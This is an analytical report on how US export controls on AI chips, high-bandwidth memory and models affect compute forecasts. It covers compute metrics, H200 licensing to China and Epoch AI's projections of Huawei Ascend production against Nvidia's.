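# How controls on AI chips and models affect compute forecasts and the pace of frontier AI

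## What the controls restrict and how AI computing power is measured

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale or transfer of goods, technology or services to foreign parties, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the specialised chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules and grants the licences. The controls first covered chips and the machines that make them. In 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to some AI models.

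AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and the chips that supply it come from a small number of companies in the United States and a few friendly economies. Supporters of the controls expect a country that cannot buy those chips to train weaker models than its rivals, or equally good ones later. Critics answer that chips still reach blocked countries, that better methods can substitute for hardware, and that a blocked country will learn to make its own chips. Both sides make claims about quantities, so it helps to know how researchers measure them.

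### Compute and capability

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces, called tokens, and nudges the parameters after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. All of this is arithmetic, mostly the multiplication of big tables of numbers, and researchers state the size of a training run by counting the operations. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common approximation for language models is

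C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, plus about four to work out the corrections. The largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public data on AI, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 600 times as much.

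AI companies use compute for final training runs, for running finished models for their users (inference), and for testing ideas before committing to a big run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research and development takes up most of their compute spending. A chip shortage can therefore hurt a developer without stopping a particular training run, because the developer may get fewer experiments done.

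More compute gives better models because it allows for a bigger model, which can represent more patterns, and more training data, which gives the model more patterns to learn. Since about 2020, researchers have found that prediction error falls by a similar step each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the same regularity in exam scores. They used the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In a regression that held release date and developer fixed, each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Ten times the compute would therefore take a model from 50% to about 69%,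 or from 80% to about 90%.

Across the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, and two models from the same company can differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they use compute. Compute is the main factor at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model of early 2025, was the best in their sample, and they attribute 88% of its performance to scale.

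That figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If the starting point is Llama 2, GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. With a lower estimate, methods and data would account for more of the score. I would still expect compute to be the largest single factor at the frontier, and the companies' budgets support this. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

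### Counting chips

Researchers measure completed computation in FLOP and computing capacity in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each number. If 100,000 of these chips ran at 40% of that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days.

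Because chips differ in performance, analysts usually convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the big chip designers' shipments, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

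The unit is convenient, but it relies on the speeds manufacturers quote, which a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. Sometimes manufacturers don't quote a speed at all. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, China's leading AI chip in 2025, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is twice the 16-bit figure.

Memory is a bigger problem. A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, and arithmetic has sped up much faster than the delivery of data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The mismatch matters most for inference, where a chip moves a lot of data for each calculation. In *AI chips*,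 Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by an index that also weighs memory and the links between chips, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed alone.

When used to judge export controls, H100e counts can overstate or understate the practical value of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* shows Huawei overtaking Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but warns that this holds for rated speed and may not hold for real work. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than the original H100, so a count in H100e understates its value for inference.

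### Effective compute, gaps and lags

The capability a developer gets from a training run depends on how much compute it uses and how well it uses it. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, an older exam similar to the one above. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives an efficiency gain of two to five times a year from that comparison. Its best guess for all training is tenfold a year, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

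Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is how much a developer would have needed to get the same model with the older methods. Chip controls directly affect only the physical compute.

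The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and its size depends heavily on what one compares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is a gap of about 14 times. Horinger's capacity is roughly 105,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), close to the 100,000 that Epoch AI's record of the largest sites lists for Colossus 1 in September 2024. One can therefore also describe the gap as a hardware delay of about two years.

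A capability lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier does, which is different from a delay in hardware. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of hacking and security skills. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A fourteenfold gap, a two-year hardware delay and a six-month capability lag may not change together.

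### How fast compute grows and where it goes

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). In 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

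The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, by about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies compute by about 16 and growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by 125, so a forecaster who confuses the two rates will be off by a factor of eight.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. The leading labs have also taken a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of that year,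 and the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. Part of the difference between growth in training compute and growth in chip supply arises because the data on training runs includes the 2023 boom, while the data on chip sales starts after it.

AI labs cannot increase their share of the world's compute forever. If two labs hold 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, the chip industry's output would limit how fast their compute could grow. This would also matter for export controls, because selling a chip to one buyer would more clearly leave one fewer for the others.

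The figure of 5 times a year is also less reliable for the past year than for 2020 to early 2025. Data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, and some releases have not followed the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the company concentrated on post-training (the further training that follows the main run) of a smaller model.

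Epoch AI used customs records and production data to calculate each country's share of the AI computing power added since 2022. The United States received 72% and China about 10%, including chips made in China. The shares are based on where chips are located, and Chinese companies may well be renting some of the chips in third countries. Smuggling also makes China's share harder to estimate.

An older projection shows a much smaller gap between China and the United States. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three. It counted chips without adjusting for their speed, and it assumed deliveries of 1.9 million H20-class chips to China over two years, a trade that the US government interrupted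 in 2025. The essay also objects to using national totals. It argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the American ones, which a country can achieve with a much smaller national total. The Horinger figures partly support this. A site with 100,000 H100e was the world's largest in 2024, but by late 2026 it had a fourteenth of the largest site's compute.

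### What the rules cover

American controls now reach four kinds of thing.

- Finished AI chips, and the servers that contain them.
- The means of making chips. These include the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
- Remote access, meaning the use of chips located abroad through a cloud or data-centre contract. In April 2026 Epoch AI could still describe this as generally permitted for Chinese customers, subject to checks on the user and the use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already noted growing interest in Congress in closing that route, and a November 2026 rule deals with overseas data centres.
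- AI models themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

The earliest measures dealt with chipmaking equipment and particular companies. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling US technology to listed firms. In October 2022 BIS restricted a whole class of product, requiring a licence to send China any chip that had both a high processing speed and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The same package tightened the controls on equipment, and the United States then worked with the Netherlands and Japan to place similar controls on their toolmakers.

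BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MAC_TOPS × b, where MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number the chip processes. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is about the same in any format. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of around 15,800, compared with the 2022 threshold of 4,800.

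Since a chip had to meet both conditions to fall under the rule, Nvidia needed to change only one of them. It sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips as its A100 and H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the condition on links. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the limit with many small, efficient chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the resulting thresholds, together with the one for memory that BIS added in December 2024:

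| Category | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | Chips with TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and performance density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that carries more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |

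Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export to China under these limits. The H20 was also much cheaper, so the gap in TPP per dollar was smaller, at 5.16 times. Both ratios compare single chips, and they hold only if the controls work and nobody else sells China a better chip.

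In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps on the number of chips, and sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained barred. The rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models of the time were close to that threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that the first to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released a month later. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The chip thresholds in the table stayed in force because they came from the earlier rules.

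A month earlier, in April 2025, the same administration had told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The new requirement applied to chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, so the government was in effect admitting that TPP alone had missed what made the chip useful. The requirement also covered the MI308, which Nvidia's competitor AMD had made for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. The government loosened its position later that year, and in December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved customers.

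### Two questions and the chain between rule and result

People who ask whether the controls work often don't distinguish between whether a control makes the restricted country fall behind the frontier and whether it changes how fast the frontier advances.

The controls can affect China's lag and the pace of frontier AI differently. China might fall a year further behind while American labs advance at the same pace as they would have without the controls. Or the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China might go to American labs that were short of them, which would speed up the frontier and widen the lag. Losing Chinese customers might also leave Nvidia with less to spend on its next chip, which would slow the frontier and could even shrink the lag without Chinese labs advancing any faster.

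Most assessments deal with the first question. Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, judges the controls by China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure, all of which concern China's position. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last. They point to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is loose, because a skilled emigrant could rebuild a spinning frame from memory but not a lithography machine that only one company in the world knows how to make. The controls may also achieve everything they were meant to even if the gap closes after ten years, provided those were the years that mattered.

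A rule affects both results indirectly, by changing which chips a country may legally buy. The chips the country obtains also depend on what it smuggles, rents abroad and makes at home. If a control removes 80 of every 100 chips that a country would have bought, and these other sources replace 40, the country is left with 60 rather than 20. Its developers then divide the chips between training, experiments and serving users. A given number of chips advances the country's frontier AI more in one large cluster than spread among many owners. What the resulting models can do depends on both compute and methods, and developers can take a shortcut through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The country's lag is how far its models trail the best in the world at the same date. The rule also affects the leading labs, through the chips that become available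 to them, the prices they pay and the revenue that their suppliers lose.

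## Legal chip sales and China's own production

China can lawfully add to its AI computing power by importing chips that the US and Chinese governments both allow and by making its own. Forecasters estimate these two sources separately because different things limit them, then add the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025, the US government decided to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers and take 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as one H100e. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained barred.

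BIS turned the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an exporter must certify that it is selling China less than half as many chips of a given model as it has sold in the United States since the model's launch. A later IAPS brief, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, puts American sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X at a little under two million, which makes the cap for China about 890,000 chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives a cap of up to one million.

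IAPS estimates that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. Those sales would total 890,000 H100e, which implies a baseline of no more than about 350,000 H100e. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Huawei alone would produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, as the Huawei model below explains. The same imports would increase that figure by about 100%, so the 250% is probably too high. Still, a single rule would have allowed China to import as much computing power as its largest chip designer makes in a year, and the gain for inference would have been larger because of the H200's memory.

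The brief also estimates what the chips could do for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have had as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. But Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.5 million H100e by late 2026, and 280,000 H200s would by then have equalled less than a fifth of its computing power. DeepSeek was also unlikely to get that many, since the largest Chinese internet companies had American licences for up to 100,000 each. With 100,000, it could in theory have served over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

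### How many H200s reached China

Very few of the permitted chips reached China. Nearly three months after the White House allowed the sales, a Commerce Department official told a House committee that, to his knowledge, the department had not approved any, Tom's Hardware reported. The US government later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But according to Brookings, Chinese companies had still not bought a single H200 by mid-May because their own government objected.

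Beijing relaxed its restrictions slightly in July, when officials told several companies that they could buy limited quantities of H200 chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and that they should favour Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, though *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

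In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Less than two weeks later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

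Nobody has published a total for deliveries, but these reports allow a rough estimate. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Several companies with 10,000 chips each would have a few tens of thousands in total. The number of H200s that lawfully reached mainland users by late 2026 is therefore probably below 100,000, which is about a tenth of the cap. At the same price, the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of it as sales to China in that quarter. Nvidia or middlemen may still own the chips, or the count, which comes from two anonymous sources, may be too high.

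Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they got. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Companies also rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, an Nvidia workstation card that complies with the American rules. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards and that Chinese orders totaled more than six million. One source expected Nvidia to deliver 5% to 10% of the cards ordered, which would be 300,000 to 600,000. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the share at 1%, or about 60,000.

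Legal imports are thus the smallest of several quantities:

legal imports = min(what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits, what Nvidia can supply, what companies want to buy)

Beijing's approval was the tightest limit on H200 sales to China, and Nvidia's production was the tightest limit on sales of the RTX PRO 5500. A forecast that used the American cap as its figure for China's 2026 imports would have been too high by a factor of about ten.

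### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the most widely used Chinese AI chips. Each Ascend has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory next to them. Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but many of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei got them through a shell company. The 910C's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from South Korea. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had barely begun to produce HBM at the start of 2026.

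Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI makes the same assumption in its model, which estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and then how many chips that memory is enough for.

Huawei's first source of HBM is a stockpile. In the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks, or ten if one in five chips fails in assembly, and the older 910B needs half as many. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 610,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the 910B, which used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM that Huawei smuggled in during 2025 replaced some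 of the stockpile, leaving enough for another 150,000.

Chinese-made HBM is the second source. Epoch AI uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for how many silicon wafers CXMT starts turning into HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a year later. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets three quarters of the resulting memory, and a smaller company, XMC, adds an amount equal to a tenth of CXMT's output. Most of this growth comes too late for 2026, because CXMT reaches the higher rate only in December and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two timing adjustments cut the estimate for the year to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which is enough for about 240,000 of the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's new chip with HBM.

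The estimate for HBM smuggled in 2026 is the weakest. Epoch AI treated the excess revenue of two Samsung memory distributors, whose sales had jumped, as smuggling and converted it into gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result, enough HBM for 80,000 chips, highly speculative.

Huawei gets around the shortage with the 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but probably uses slower memory of the kind found in phones and laptops. For the 950PR, the model relies on a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 in 2026.

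Both versions of the 950 run at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979, so each counts as about half an H100e in Epoch AI's model. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, but based on 16-bit speeds it counts as about 0.8 H100e. The older 910C scores higher because its logic dies are much larger than the 950's.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e (rounded) |
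|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The same method projects that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's average chip is nearly seven times as fast. Huawei's output, measured in H100e, is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the confidence intervals.

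The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This only weakly supports the modelled total, because half of that total already comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Chips with foreign HBM, most of which can't be replaced once the stockpile is gone, account for over 40% of the year's computing power. Chips with Chinese HBM account for about 120,000 H100e, around half a percent of Nvidia's output.

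Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is better suited to the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, than to the second, when it generates the answer. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

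Price and system design partly make up for the weaker performance of Huawei's 950DT. At an assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two move the same amount of data per dollar. Huawei also plans to ship systems in late 2026 that link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Traffic between distant chips in such a large system may get congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system handles it.

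### Why memory is the limit now and chip speed later

Epoch AI extends the model to 2028 on the assumption that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. It splits the resulting gap into two factors:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM)

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 CXMT starts 100,000 HBM wafers a month and wastes fewer of them, which reduces Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times. Its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to about 9 times because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. Nvidia then produces nearly 100 million H100e a year, about 100 times Huawei's roughly one million.

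American controls block Huawei from buying foreign HBM and also cover some of the tools for making it. An HBM stack consists of memory dies with copper running vertically through them, and exporting the machines that deposit the copper requires a licence. The machines that etch the holes for the copper come mainly from two suppliers, Lam Research of America and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the controls cover only Lam. The machines for thinning, cutting and bonding the dies are mostly uncontrolled. Because China can still buy so much of the equipment, the controls can slow its HBM production but are unlikely to stop it.

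Lithography limits the speed of Chinese chips. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

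Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, but defects then ruin more of them. If defects fall at random with density d, the share of good dies of area A is

yield = e^(−dA)

At a defect density where 70% of phone-chip-sized dies (137 square millimetres) work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. This is probably why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. It plans to put more or larger dies in each package for its later chips. The first of these chips to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

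The two factors also explain why smuggled memory would help so little. Epoch AI considers a 2028 scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide, worth more than $40 billion. Huawei would then have eleven times its domestic supply, about as much as Nvidia. But each gigabyte would still support only a ninth as much computing power as in Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's output would rise from about one million H100e to eleven million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Even that would require SMIC to supply eleven times as many logic dies, and whether it could is not tested in the model.

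The ninefold figure depends on Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which doesn't exist yet, will carry 256 gigabytes of HBM. Early reports put it at a terabyte, and more recent ones go as low as 192 gigabytes. At a terabyte per chip, Nvidia could make only a quarter as many chips from the same memory, and the gap in 2028 would be closer to 25 than to 100. I trust any particular ratio less than the conclusion that Huawei stays far behind.

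### The outlook to 2030 and beyond

Chinese memory makers plan to keep expanding. In an optimistic scenario for the end of 2030, Epoch AI assumes they start two million memory wafers a month, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. China would then start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. This calculation is very rough because it depends on the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Huawei's output would still be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 production in the model.

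For the years after that, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies to fit more transistors in the same area. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said this would give Huawei chips equivalent to the 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, according to Fortune (2026), which estimates that Huawei is currently about five years behind TSMC.

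LogicFolding is a sensible choice for Huawei because American controls don't cover most of the machines that bond dies together, and Chinese industry is strong in packaging. But stacking lowers yield, since a stack of two dies works only if both are good. At the defect rate in the example, about half of all stacks of two phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre AI dies. Stacked logic also traps heat, which is a bigger problem for an Ascend drawing hundreds of watts than for a phone chip drawing perhaps 10. Huawei is starting with phones and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips should have stacked logic two years earlier, on a denser process.

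### Two comparisons

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, also concluded that Huawei could not catch Nvidia. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, the analysis puts Huawei several generations behind, with the gap growing by several measures. Epoch AI's projection agrees once the foreign memory and the 950PR are included. Huawei then goes from almost 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 towards 1% in 2028, unless slower memory or smuggling makes up for the loss of the stockpile. Epoch AI's fall from 200 to 100 seems to contradict this because it leaves out both the foreign memory and the 950PR.

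Huawei's lag is also used to support opposite policies, depending on what one thinks causes it. Tom's Hardware suggests that if Huawei cannot catch up, there is less reason for controls, while McGuire argues that the controls should stay. The first argument works only if Huawei would be just as far behind without the controls, which is hard to believe because they restrict its memory supply and its choice of manufacturing process.

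Huawei's Horinger data centre helps check the estimate of the company's chip production. Its 105,000 H100e of computing capacity would take roughly 130,000 of the 910C chip or 210,000 of the 950. Huawei's modelled production for 2026 could fill about eight such sites. One data centre can't confirm a national total, but it shows that Huawei can assemble its chips in very large numbers at one site. If analysts found 20 more sites like it, the production estimate would be far too low.

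### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

The main objection to the controls is that they help create a Chinese competitor to the American chip industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the sales, says that they keep China dependent on American technology, while bans force its companies to innovate. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he repeated this to Congress in December 2026.

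The figures for the Chinese market partly support him. Nvidia once had about 95% of it, according to Tom's Hardware, and its share of the market for data-centre chips has since fallen to almost nothing. Huawei nearly doubled its output of Ascend chips between 2025 and 2026. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* urges readers to take that goal seriously. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's wider response as a "whole-of-nation effort" and predicts that controls will do little to slow Chinese innovation in the long run.

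The argument seems strongest to me when applied to software. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI labs push it to its limits and report what breaks. If Chinese labs have to use Ascends, Huawei gets the same kind of help, and Epoch AI accepts that this could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest. Each H200 that a Chinese lab buys slightly weakens this effect.

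But market share is a poor measure of computing power. Suppose that Chinese companies supply 20 of the 100 units China buys, and that the world buys 1,000. Controls then stop the imports, Chinese production doubles to 40, and the world total triples to 3,000. The Chinese companies' share of their home market rises from 20% to 100%, but their share of the world market falls from 2% to 1.3%, and China gets 40 new units instead of 100. The real situation is similar, in that Huawei leads the Chinese market with less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

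Supporters of the controls also doubt that sales would make Beijing ease its push to produce its own chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's policy centre, Perry World House, describes a two-track approach in which China builds up its own industry while buying American chips for research. Looser controls then help with both. The H200 episode fits this view. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing rationed them and told companies to use Chinese processors where they could. Critics of the controls can reply that by 2026, years of bans had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. The episode can't settle whether they are right, but it suggests that lifting controls now would not restore China's old dependence on American chips.

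The controls reduce China's computing power if they prevent more imports than the extra domestic production they provoke. This is fairly clearly the case for 2026. If China had been able and willing to buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would have received 2.3 million H100e, over two and a half times everything Huawei made. In that case, the controls would have reduced China's supply even if Huawei would have produced nothing without them. This assumes that Beijing would have admitted the chips, which its treatment of the H200 makes uncertain. If it would have kept out Blackwell chips too, its own policy is responsible for some of the shortage.

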